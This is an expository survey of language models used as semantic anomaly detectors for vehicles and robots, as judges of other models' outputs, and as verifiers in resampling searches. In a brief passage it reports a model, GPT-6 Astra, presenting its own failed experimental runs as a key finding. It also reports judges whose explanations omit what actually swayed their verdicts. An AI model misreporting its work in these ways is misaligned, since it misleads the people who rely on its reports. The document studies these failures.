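Some anomalies are unusual combinations of familiar things. Tesla's driver assistance has disengaged because of switched-off traffic lights carried on a lorry, and has braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) calls these cases semantic anomalies. The car's vision system may correctly identify a traffic light, but the car then wrongly responds as if the light were controlling traffic. A language model can often recognise that the light is cargo because its training data describe what traffic lights are for and how lorries carry goods.

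Elhafsi and colleagues recreated such cases in a driving simulator. Twice a second, an object detector turned the camera image into a list of descriptions such as "traffic light on a truck". The scaffold put this list into a prompt that instructed text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, to reason about whether anything in the scene could confuse the car.

The model caught 92% of 50 anomalies, with a false-positive rate of 22%. A statistical detector that measured how unusual the image looked caught only 48%, with a false-positive rate of 21%. The scoring was lenient for both, counting an anomaly as caught if there was a single alarm at any point while it was in view.

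The language model's false alarms occurred mainly at ordinary traffic lights, where it wrongly flagged 46% of observations. Many came from errors by the object detector, which sometimes described a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard. When given correct descriptions, the model caught all 50 anomalies and its overall false-positive rate fell to 8%.

### A fast detector that calls a slower model

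A model that reasons in words may be too slow for a moving machine. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-4 took an average of 18.9 seconds to reason about a scene, during which a drone flying at 2.5 metres per second covers 47 metres. A small model calculated an embedding in 0.028 seconds on the drone's own computer.

The design combines a fast anomaly detector with a language model. The detector compares each observation's embedding with stored normal ones. If the anomaly score passes a threshold, the scaffold queries the language model about whether the anomaly is dangerous and which fallback to choose, such as landing elsewhere. Meanwhile, the drone follows a path that keeps every fallback possible. In one flight, a keyboard on the ground triggered the fast detector, and the language model correctly let the drone land as planned.

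With this kind of planning, the drone in 500 simulated flights always reached the fallback that the model chose, compared with 15% of the time when it began planning a recovery only after detecting the danger. But the simulation assumed that the model would answer within 1.5 seconds, and GPT-4 took far longer when it reasoned step by step.

The fast detector was also accurate. On the simulated driving scenes, embeddings from the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral caught 95% of anomalies with a 5% false-positive rate, while GPT-4 caught 74% with a 19% false-positive rate. But the embedding detector had the advantage of a store of normal scenes, which GPT-4 lacked, so the results are better evidence that normal examples help than that embeddings work better than reasoning.

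A second stage also raises the share of alarms that are real. In a simulated air-taxi test, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning intervened in response to 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones. If those rates applied to the alarms in the earlier example, about 85 of the 95 real alarms and 500 of the 4,995 false ones would remain, so roughly one alarm in seven would be real, up from one in 50.

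Later systems changed when the slow model runs and what it does. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) presents FORTRESS, which uses models to identify safe places and possible dangers during normal operation. When a monitor raises an alarm, the robot can then plan a way out without waiting for a long answer. FORTRESS classified dangers more accurately than slow reasoning models prompted on the spot.

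*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) uses a vision-language model to discard alarms caused by harmless events. Its detector, for robots that learn tasks from human demonstrations, compares small patches of the camera image with stored demonstrations. If enough patches differ by more than a conformal threshold, the model, Qwen 2.5, receives a description of the task, the current image, a matching normal image and a map of the suspicious areas. It then classifies the event as a robot failure, such as dropping a soldering iron, or as harmless, such as someone walking past.

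The complete system caught 85.8% of failures but wrongly flagged 25.2% of other observations. A conformal threshold doesn't prevent these false alarms, because the demonstrations used to set it contained few unusual but harmless observations. The filter removed many false alarms but caused the system to miss a few more failures.

### Newer models on the road

Vision-language models now take the camera image directly, which avoids the mistakes of a separate object detector. In *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025) had about 30 of these models judge whether real traffic photographs showed anomalous scenes. GPT-5 detected 77% of the anomalies, Gemini 2.5 Pro 70% and Claude Opus 4.1 only 38%. GPT-5 took 28.7 seconds per image, long enough for a car at 50 kilometres an hour to travel about 400 metres.

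More specific questions improved detection. Gemini 2.0 Flash caught 62% of anomalies with the plain question and 90% when it first described the street, the signs and signals, the moving objects and the weather separately. Its precision also rose slightly.

Training helped even more. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, fine-tuned on thousands of labelled photographs, caught 91% of anomalies with 97% precision and took 0.08 seconds. Gemini drafted the labels and people checked them, so the model may have scored well partly because it learned what Gemini labels as anomalous. The test set also had about as many anomalous scenes as normal ones. If only one scene in 1,000 were anomalous, the same error rates would give a precision of about 3%.

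An odd scene doesn't always require an unusual response. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope et al., 2026) therefore tests whether the car acted appropriately. For example, it is wrong to stop for a stop sign on a billboard or to drive over a fire hose. Qwen3.8-27B watches the first part of a video and predicts what a good driver would do. It then receives a description of the car's actual movement and applies a fixed rule to decide whether that movement matches the prediction.

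On 235 computer-generated clips, this method caught 77% of wrong actions, compared with 54% when the model judged the whole clip at once, but the false-positive rate rose from 7% to 12%. In a variant with a hand-picked cut-off point for each clip, the median delay was 46.9 seconds, although most clips last only five seconds. This delay makes the monitor more useful for reviewing recorded drives than for stopping a car.

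### Sensor readings, logs and tables

Much machine data consists of sensor readings over time, with no scene to interpret. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested two open models on simulated spacecraft readings in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection in Aerospace Software*. The readings contained faults such as a frozen sensor or a slowly drifting one, which are harder to catch than a sudden spike because each reading can look normal by itself.

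*Towards Understanding LLM-Based Log Anomaly Detection* (Li, Wang and Lu, 2026) compares prompting language models with training them further to detect anomalies in computer logs. *LLM-Enhanced Log Anomaly Detection* (Patel, 2026) compares GPT-4 with classical methods on the same task. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) covers security logs. *LLM as Detector* (2026) uses a language model, with examples in its prompt, to find anomalies in tables, including Annthyroid, a set of thyroid patients' records.

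| Data | Measure | Prompted model | Other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft, one signal | F1 | 0.71 | 0.53, trained network |
| Spacecraft, several signals | F1 | 0.56 | 0.93, trained network |
| Computer logs, Li and colleagues | F1 | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.99, language model after training |
| Computer logs, Patel | F1 | 0.91, GPT-4 with examples | 0.90, random forest; 0.97, small trained language model |
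| Security logs | Anomalies caught | 88%, Llama | 25%, OpenSearch |
| Thyroid records | Benchmark score | 0.48 | 0.55, isolation forest; 0.78, best method |

The spacecraft models did well on single signals but badly on several at once, where they flagged ordinary fluctuations in healthy sensors as faults. The best language model averaged an F1 of 0.61 over all nine tasks. Flagging every reading as anomalous would score 0.67, because half of the test readings were anomalous.

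The models detected anomalies better when they predicted the next readings and the program measured the error than when they pointed out anomalies directly. Predicting readings raised the average F1 of DeepSeek-V3 by 14 points and that of Qwen3 by 20. It also produces a numerical score, to which a builder can apply a conformal threshold.

Liu and colleagues also replayed data from a real satellite fault in July 2022. Qwen3 raised the alarm promptly when a gyroscope failed, but it had already raised two false alarms. Adding an example of normal data to the prompt removed both false alarms. Using similar normal data retrieved from the archive instead led to a longer false alarm of more than four minutes.

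The two log studies got different results from prompting, probably because Li and colleagues prompted an older and much smaller model. It detected only 37% of anomalies in one supercomputer's logs, and about half its alarms on another dataset were false. These scores are somewhat inflated because they exclude answers that contained no valid label. GPT-4 did much better in Patel's tests, and it had a clear advantage when labels were scarce. With 1% of the labels on one dataset, it scored 89.1, compared with 71.3 for a random forest, a classical method that combines many decision trees. Trained language models outperformed GPT-4 once they had about a quarter of the labels.

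GPT-4 took 890 milliseconds per prediction, while the random forest took 0.3 milliseconds. GPT-4 also cost $8.40 per 1,000 predictions, so a million predictions a day would cost $8,400 a day. Fast decision models such as Jev have removed most of that cost, but Patel's accuracy figures don't apply to them.

The security result favours the language model most clearly. OpenSearch's statistical detector raised no false alarms but missed 38 of 51 anomalies, whereas Llama missed six. Llama's false-positive rate of 8.3% is based on only two false alarms in 24 normal cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 26%. At the upper end, false alarms would far outnumber real ones in a company where attacks are rare.

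A language model can also write the detector instead of acting as one. *LLM as an Algorithmist* (2025) uses a model to write code that improves existing detectors for tables, and *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* (2026) does something similar for time series. The resulting program can run on every reading without further calls to the model. For high-volume data, this seems a better use of the model's general knowledge than sending it every row.

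### What the models miss

Language models are poor at noticing unusual numbers when the threshold depends on the machine. Patel gives the example of a memory reading that is abnormal for a particular system. The text around such a number may look ordinary.

Language models also miss errors in the information they receive, because a wrong description can be plausible and contain little evidence of the mistake. When Elhafsi and colleagues tested whether a language model could catch mistakes by a car's object detector, the model caught 9% of them. A statistical method that estimates the detector's uncertainty caught 80%, at a similar false-positive rate.

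Adejumo and colleagues found a gap that matters more for safety. In the variant with hand-picked cut-off points, the monitor caught 65 of 70 unnecessary reactions, such as braking for a picture, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard.

Some robot failures have no visible cause. In tests by Elhafsi and colleagues, a robot arm sometimes reached repeatedly for empty parts of the table, even when nothing in the scene could confuse it. A statistical method called STAC looks for such behaviour by checking whether a robot's successive plans agree with each other. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that STAC caught 99% of erratic failures in a box-closing task, while a vision-language model was used to detect robots that made no progress. But Rolland and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 0.54 for STAC on soldering, so it does not work well for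 every task.

Two-stage systems miss additional anomalies because the language model never receives the ones that the first detector fails to flag. For example, Rolland and colleagues' detector matches each image to the most similar moment in the demonstrations, so if a robot presses the right buttons in the wrong order, every image may look normal.

### Why a verdict carries no guarantee

When a language model answers only "anomalous" or "normal", its false-alarm rate can exceed the limit an operator has chosen. The operator can estimate the rate by running the prompt on 99 normal cases, but if the model flags 20 of them, there is no threshold to raise to reduce false alarms.

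A numerical score solves part of the problem. The operator can ask the model for a probability, score the 99 normal cases and set the threshold at the 95th-lowest score. The 5% limit then holds as it would for a distance, provided that future normal cases resemble the old ones and the model and prompt stay the same. But coarse scores can make the detector useless. If ten of the 99 normal cases receive the top score of 5, the threshold is also 5, and no case can exceed it.

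The operator can also have the statistical detector raise every alarm and allow the language model only to cancel alarms, as Rolland and colleagues do. False alarms then can't become more frequent than the statistical threshold allows, whatever the model answers. The model may still cancel the alarm for a real fault, and only tests on known faults can show how often that happens.

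## Judging the quality of another system's output

A judge rates how good an output is, whereas a detector detects whether something is abnormal. Developers use language models to judge chatbot answers, code and complete agent runs. The scaffold gives the judge the task, the output and the criteria, then uses the verdict to pick the better of two answers, reject code or count how often an agent succeeds.

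The judge also needs the right evidence. The question and answer may be enough to judge advice, but a judge of code should also see test results, and a judge of an agent run needs the log. If a bicycle-hire company's agent reports refunding a customer, only the log shows whether the payment went through.

### Why agreement with people seemed enough

Much of the early case for model judges came from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). The researchers showed language models pairs of chatbot answers to MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and compared the models' choices with those of 58 experts. They also used votes from Chatbot Arena, where thousands of people had chosen between two chatbots' answers. Strong model judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as experts agreed with one another.

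Open-ended questions have no answer key, so human preference was the natural standard for judging answers. If a model judge disagrees with an expert no more often than a second expert would, replacing the expert with the model seems to lose nothing.

Two judges with the same agreement rate can make very different errors. Experts may disagree in scattered ways that mostly cancel out over many comparisons, but if a model's disagreements all favour longer answers, a ranking of chatbots based on its judgments will put the wordiest ones too high.

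### Agreement corrected for chance

Some agreement also happens by chance. Suppose a judge and a person each mark 100 answers as good or bad.

| | Person: good | Person: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: good | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Judge: bad | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 85 answers. But if each had marked answers at random, at the same overall rates, they would still have agreed on 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 78% of them. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the judge fills:

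κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of answers on which the two agree, and p_e is the share on which random marking would make them agree. Here κ is 0.07/0.22, or about 0.32, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A judge that marked every answer as good would also agree with the person on 85 answers, but its kappa would be 0.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges this way. On MT-Bench, the judges' raw agreement with people was 79% to 85%, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement.

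Chance agreement explains only part of the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 84.9% and its kappa of 0.51. People could pick the first answer, the second or a tie, so chance agreement is about one third, which would give a kappa of about 0.77. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because the raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie and kappa includes them. Soumik, who counted ties in both measures, found raw agreement of only 58% to 71%. So the judges seem fairly good at picking the answer people prefer, but much worse at recognising when people have no preference.

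### Taste and correctness

Agreement with human preferences is also weak evidence that a judge can spot a wrong answer. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests this ability with difficult pairs of answers, one objectively correct and one incorrect. A judge built on GPT-4o scored 56.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Judges have improved a great deal since then. The table shows some of Norman and colleagues' results from spring 2026.

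| Judge | Released | MT-Bench, κ | JudgeBench, κ | JudgeBench, raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.451 | 0.309 | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 0.465 | 0.283 | 66.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.451 | 0.487 | 75.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 81.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.511 | 0.841 | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 95.6% |

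GPT-4o scored higher in this table than in 2024, probably because the prompt and scoring rules differed, so the table's scores are best compared only with each other. The researchers switched off built-in reasoning in some newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these models may be better judges than their scores suggest. JudgeBench has been public since 2024, so models may also have seen its questions in training, which could have raised their scores.

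Over two years of OpenAI models, judges' kappa (agreement corrected for chance) nearly doubled on correctness but barely changed on preference. A judge can check a calculation by redoing it, so a model that is better at mathematics also judges it better. That skill doesn't help it predict whether someone will prefer a friendly answer to a brisk one, and people disagree about such preferences, which limits how well any judge can do.

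A builder can't assume that a model that judges one kind of task well will judge another well. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. If ordinary software can check correctness, for instance by running a test suite, the builder can use the judge only for qualities that tests miss, such as the code's readability.

### Position

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Showing the judge the same two answers in both orders tests for this. An unbiased judge picks the same answer both times, but a strongly biased one changes its choice because it keeps picking whichever answer is in the position it favours.

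Norman and colleagues used MT-Bench to measure how far the first-listed answer's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Repeating the same prompt wouldn't have exposed this position bias, because Qwen 3 8B made nearly the same biased choices each time. Its verdicts had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect.

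Later results on position bias seem to conflict. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no such bias in any of the language models from 2026 that it tested as judges, although it found it in all eight typed decision models. But in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), which didn't allow ties in its main comparison, swapping the order of the summaries reversed 24% of GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts and 53% of DeepSeek-V3.1's.

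The difficulty of the comparisons probably explains much of the difference. The study that found no bias used fairly simple items, whereas two summaries of the same article can be almost equally good. A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose

P(first) = 1 / (1 + e^−(d + b)),

where P(first) is the chance that the judge picks the first-listed answer, d is that answer's lead in quality and b is the push from its position. With b = 1, the judge picks the first of two equally good answers 73% of the time. If one answer leads by 4, the judge picks it 99% of the time when it comes first and still 95% of the time when it comes second.

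Norman and colleagues' results mostly fit this explanation. Swapping the order changed 7.7% of Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts on MT-Bench and 25.3% on the harder JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were steadier on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, but they judged nearly all the JudgeBench pairs correctly, so those pairs weren't hard for them.

The cause of position bias is less clear. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on pairs of summaries, showing each pair in both orders. The model chose the second-listed summary both times for 794 pairs, and the first-listed summary both times for only one. One proposed explanation, that models pay more attention to earlier text, can't account for this result.

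Position can also influence a judge that scores one answer at a time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the judge's scores depend on the order in which the rubric lists the possible scores. Its remedy is to average the judge's scores over several calls, arranged so that each possible score appears equally often at each place in the list. This takes ten calls for a five-point rubric.

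### Length and formatting

The effect of an answer's length on a judge's verdict is harder to isolate than the effect of its position. A researcher can swap the order of two answers without altering either, but lengthening an answer changes its content. If a judge tends to choose longer answers, it may be biased towards length, or the longer answers may be better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues that researchers can't tell which explanation is right from the verdicts alone, so a statistical correction for length depends on what they assumed beforehand.

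Soumik tested whether judges favour longer answers even when the extra length adds no information. In 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts, so a fair judge should call a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, so some judges rewarded padding. All four recognised missing content. In 25 other pairs, one answer was complete and the other was the same answer cut to about 40% of its length, and every judge preferred the complete one at least 88% of the time.

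Norman and colleagues found a more reassuring result on MT-Bench, where the correlation between the difference in answer length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. But complete answers tend to be longer and better, so even a fair judge should show some correlation, which makes a value this close to zero puzzling. The padded pairs are better evidence because the two answers in each pair state the same facts.

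Formatting had a larger effect. Soumik compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold type. On the same scale, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o.

The judges would be right to favour markdown if people find formatted text easier to read, but most of the judges favoured it much more than people did. In a small sample of 30 pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

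These preferences may come from training on human ratings, since careful answers are often longer and better laid out. None of these experiments tests that explanation.

### Is it bias, or is the judge's own answer better?

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to favour its own outputs beyond what their quality warrants. Counting how often a model picks its own answer doesn't measure this, because a strong model's answer may often be the better one.

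Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to hold quality constant. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two further models scored every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their scores were within 0.25 points of each other. They then had each model compare its own answers with other models' equally good answers twice, with the order swapped, and counted how often it chose its own both times.

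They subtracted a baseline, which was how often the same judge chose a designated answer both times when other models had written both answers:

self-preference = P(own answer chosen twice) − P(designated answer chosen twice).

Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, a self-preference of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%, a preference of 22.9 points for other models' answers.

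The method has two weaknesses. First, which answers count as "equally good" depends on the two scoring models, whose scores had a rank correlation of only 0.658. Second, the baseline doesn't remove a judge's general preference for a style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. The designated answer in the baseline can come from any of the other models, so a preference for bulleted lists, for example, averages out there. A judge that prefers lists and also writes them will therefore still choose its own answers unusually often, even if it doesn't favor them for being its own.

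In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in writing style by having ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each choose sets of 20 story elements from the same 200 prewritten sentences. The models then rated all the sets on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had chosen them.

Kimi K2.6 gave its own sets 1.09 points more than the others, but this gap alone doesn't show strong self-preference, because nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's sets highly. Chae and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the effect of a judge rating its own sets from the judge's severity and the quality of the selecting model's sets. After they excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, that effect averaged 0.003 points.

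These results conflict less than they seem to. The 20 models Yang and colleagues tested had an average self-preference of under two percentage points because positive and negative biases nearly cancelled out. Chae and colleagues also found that judges varied widely around their average. Language models may have little self-preference on average, but a builder uses a particular model, which could be strongly biased for or against its own output.

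One proposed cause of self-preference is familiarity, since a model's own text contains the words it predicts as most likely. Chae and colleagues doubt this because judges didn't favour their own sets of story elements on average, even though each model's recognisable habits in choosing them should have made its sets seem familiar. Similar training also seems to matter little. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) found that judges trained to have different characters scored identical stories differently, but favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly.

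### Preferring machine work to better human work

Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. People grade the results against the standard they expect of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met that standard on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better human work.

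The models may be biased towards their own output, or they may not recognise what makes the human work better. The second explanation is plausible for tasks that depend on taste. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's style, while a human designer produced a simple one.

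Epoch could separate the two explanations by having each model compare human work with another model's output. If the models still preferred the other model's output, they would share a taste that differs from Epoch's, and replacing the judge with another model wouldn't help.

In a pilot experiment from the earlier round, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. If a builder's scaffold had used GPT-6 Astra to check its own experiment, the model might well have approved it.

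### The effect of a label

A judge that can't recognise its own work may still score work differently when told who produced it. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues took sets that a judge had scored about equally and labelled each as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half the labels were false. The label "your own selection" raised scores by an average of 0.43 points out of seven, whether or not it was true. The actual source of the selection had no clear effect.

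All ten judges gave work higher scores when it was labelled as their own. Six of them scored work higher than unlabelled work when it was labelled as their own, and lower when it was labelled as another model's.

The researchers repeated the experiment with research proposals. The "own" label raised ratings of novelty by 0.24 points out of ten and lowered ratings of feasibility by 0.12, so the label doesn't simply make judges more generous. These shifts are small, but they could decide a close comparison. They matter most for systems that ask a model to write a draft and then score "your draft". Such systems can leave out the word "your" with no downside.

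### Reasons that leave out the cause

Builders often ask a judge to explain its verdict, partly to check that it used the right criteria. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations reveal the influence of irrelevant labels. They gave six judges pairs of answers, labelled one answer in each pair as written in 1950 and the other as written in 2025, and then swapped the labels. They measured how much the swap changed the judges' choices and how often the explanations mentioned the dates.

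| Judge | Shift, factual answers | Explanations mentioning dates | Shift, creative writing | Explanations mentioning dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% | 16 points | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 points | 0% | 14 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 points | 57% | 29 points | 5% |

GPT-4o chose the first factual answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer had the newer date, but never mentioned the date. Claude 3 Haiku's choices on creative writing shifted by 71 points, and it didn't mention the date either. The judges also tended to prefer answers labelled human-written to those labelled machine-written, and almost never acknowledged this.

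A judge could reasonably consider a date when assessing a scientific question, and the judges wrote only brief explanations, which have to leave most things out. A brief explanation that omits a label is therefore poor evidence that the label had no effect. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may disclose such influences more often.

A judge's explanation is useful as a list of claims to check. If one claim is that an answer omits the deposit on a hired bicycle, a person can look for the deposit. But the explanation doesn't reliably show what produced the verdict, and the omission may not have affected it. To find out whether a feature matters, a builder has to change only that feature and run the judge again. Features worth testing include dates, author labels and text inside the judged item, since all of these can influence the verdict.

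### Judges that don't use the evidence

A judge may also ignore information that should matter. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested this on 26 models that judge answers to questions about images. Each judge scored an answer from 1 to 10, then scored it again after the researchers replaced the image with a black rectangle. A good judge should lower the score sharply, because it can no longer confirm that the answer is right.

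The measure is the drop in score as a share of the largest possible drop, averaged over all items. It was 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.68 for Claude Opus 4.5 and only 0.19 for GPT-5.1. At these averages, an answer that first got a 9 would fall to about 1.7, 3.6 and 7.5, respectively. GPT-5.1's drop was also only 0.30 when the researchers replaced the right image with an unrelated one, but it was the full 1.0 when they replaced the question with an unrelated one. Its scores therefore depended far more on whether the answer fit the question than on whether it fit the image.

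Reasoning before scoring helped. It increased the drop for the black rectangle from 0.11 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 0.54 to 0.68 for Claude Opus 4.5.

A builder can run a similar test on a judge of agent runs by giving it a blank log, or the log of a different run. If the score hardly changes, the judge is probably relying on the agent's own account of what it did.

### What the remedies repair

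The first three rows of the table come from Soumik, who compared remedies on the same five judges, and show gains and losses in percentage points of agreement. "Clear-cut pairs" are those from LLMBar. The last row comes from Yang and colleagues, who had each judge choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then took a majority vote.

| Remedy | What improved | Cost | What remained |
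|---|---|---|---|
| Ask in both orders and call disagreements a tie | Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 4.7 points on MT-Bench | Two calls | Little change in formatting bias; GPT-4o lost 11.1 points on clear-cut pairs |
| Reason step by step | Claude Sonnet 4 gained 7 points on MT-Bench and 13 on clear-cut pairs | One longer call | Claude's formatting bias fell only from 0.68 to 0.49 |
| Both of these, with a rubric | Claude gained 11.5 points on MT-Bench and Gemini 2.5 Flash 7.5 | Two longer calls | Llama 3.3 70B lost 13 points on clear-cut pairs; Claude's formatting bias rose to 0.73 |
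| Compare one quality at a time | Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average in strongly biased models | Two longer calls | More than two thirds of the bias |

A method that makes a judge agree more with people can also make it more biased. The combined method gave Claude its best score on MT-Bench but slightly increased its preference for markdown, which a builder who measured only agreement would have missed. None of the methods reduced length bias in every judge.

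The best remedy also depends on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o gained no more than two points from any method on MT-Bench, which could easily be chance with 400 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined method reached 71.0% at about $0.001 per verdict, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached 69.5% at about $0.015. The cheaper model did about as well, but the scores are too close to show which judge is better.

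If the judge returns probabilities, a builder can average them over both orders instead of calling every disagreement a tie. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* uses this method, which removes position bias because each answer appears once in each place. It also keeps information about how strongly the judge preferred each answer, which the tie rule discards. If a judge gives an answer a 95% chance of being better when it comes first and 45% when it comes second, the average is 70%, so that answer is still rated better.

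Removing a biasing cue before judging is often simpler than getting the model to ignore it. The scaffold can hide author names and dates, and Soumik recommends converting all answers to the same format before comparing chatbots. This doesn't suit every task, because clear formatting may be part of what makes a set of instructions good. Length is harder to standardise, since shortening an answer can remove something useful. Adding more judges won't remove a bias they all share, and even a small bias can grow when a system optimises its outputs against the judge.

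## Using a judge's verdicts to steer search and training

When a judge is used only to measure average quality, scattered mistakes may do little harm because most of them cancel out. They matter more when a program acts on individual verdicts, for example by keeping the highest-scoring of ten answers, running a tournament between candidates, stopping work when the judge reports that a task is complete, or training a model to earn higher scores. All of these uses favour outputs that the judge overrates.

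Suppose a judge scores 100 bicycle repair guides, and each score is too high or too low by a random amount. The average score will be nearly right, but part of the top-scoring guide's lead is probably due to random error.

### Trying until something passes

The simplest search is resampling. A model keeps producing answers, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the scaffold returns one that passes. Suppose 20% of the answers are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 18 of the 20 right ones and 8 of the 80 wrong ones, so 18 of the 26 accepted answers, or 69%, are right. This calculation uses the same precision formula as for alarms, with right answers in place of faults.

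If only 2% of attempts are right, the same verifier accepts 18 right and 98 wrong answers per 1,000 attempts, so about 16% of the accepted answers are right.

Further attempts make it more likely that something passes, but they don't make a passing answer more likely to be right. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of returning a right answer within n attempts as

S(n) = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ),

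where a is the share of attempts that are right and accepted, and s is the share accepted. As n grows, S(n) approaches a/s, which is the precision.

| Attempts | 20% right: at least one right attempt | 20% right: right answer returned | 2% right: at least one right attempt | 2% right: right answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 89% | 66% | 18% | 11% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 69% | 87% | 16% |

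On the harder task, 100 attempts will probably include a right answer, but the scaffold returns a right answer only 16% of the time. Making the verifier accept every right answer would raise that figure only to 17%, while cutting its false-positive rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to 65%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed this limit on short programming tasks. They used each task's original tests as the verifier and a much larger hidden set of tests as the ground truth. One program, which had to return the positive numbers in a list, wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Passing programs from weaker models were more often wrong, and many of those models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

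Long searches can also make results worse. Easy tasks produce a passing program within a few attempts, so programs that pass only after many attempts come mostly from hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues compared four models and found that, if a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for every model, even if computation was free.

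A later result seems to contradict theirs, but it measures something different. Iyengar found that the original tests accepted 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs but only 1.5% of those by Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model. This is the share of wrong programs that pass, whereas the earlier study measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass. Only about 3% of its passing programs are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, the figure is about 12%. The strong model's figure is lower because it writes far fewer wrong programs, even though a larger share of them pass. Since both shares depend on the model, a builder who changes the model has to measure the verifier again.

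Asking more judges doesn't always help. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language-model judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024. On competition mathematics, at least six of the eight accepted a third of the wrong answers, and a majority vote over nine calls changed the final success rate by no more than 0.3 points. On graduate-level science questions, majorities accepted fewer wrong answers than single judges did, and with 64 attempts the nine-call vote raised the success rate by 4.8 points.

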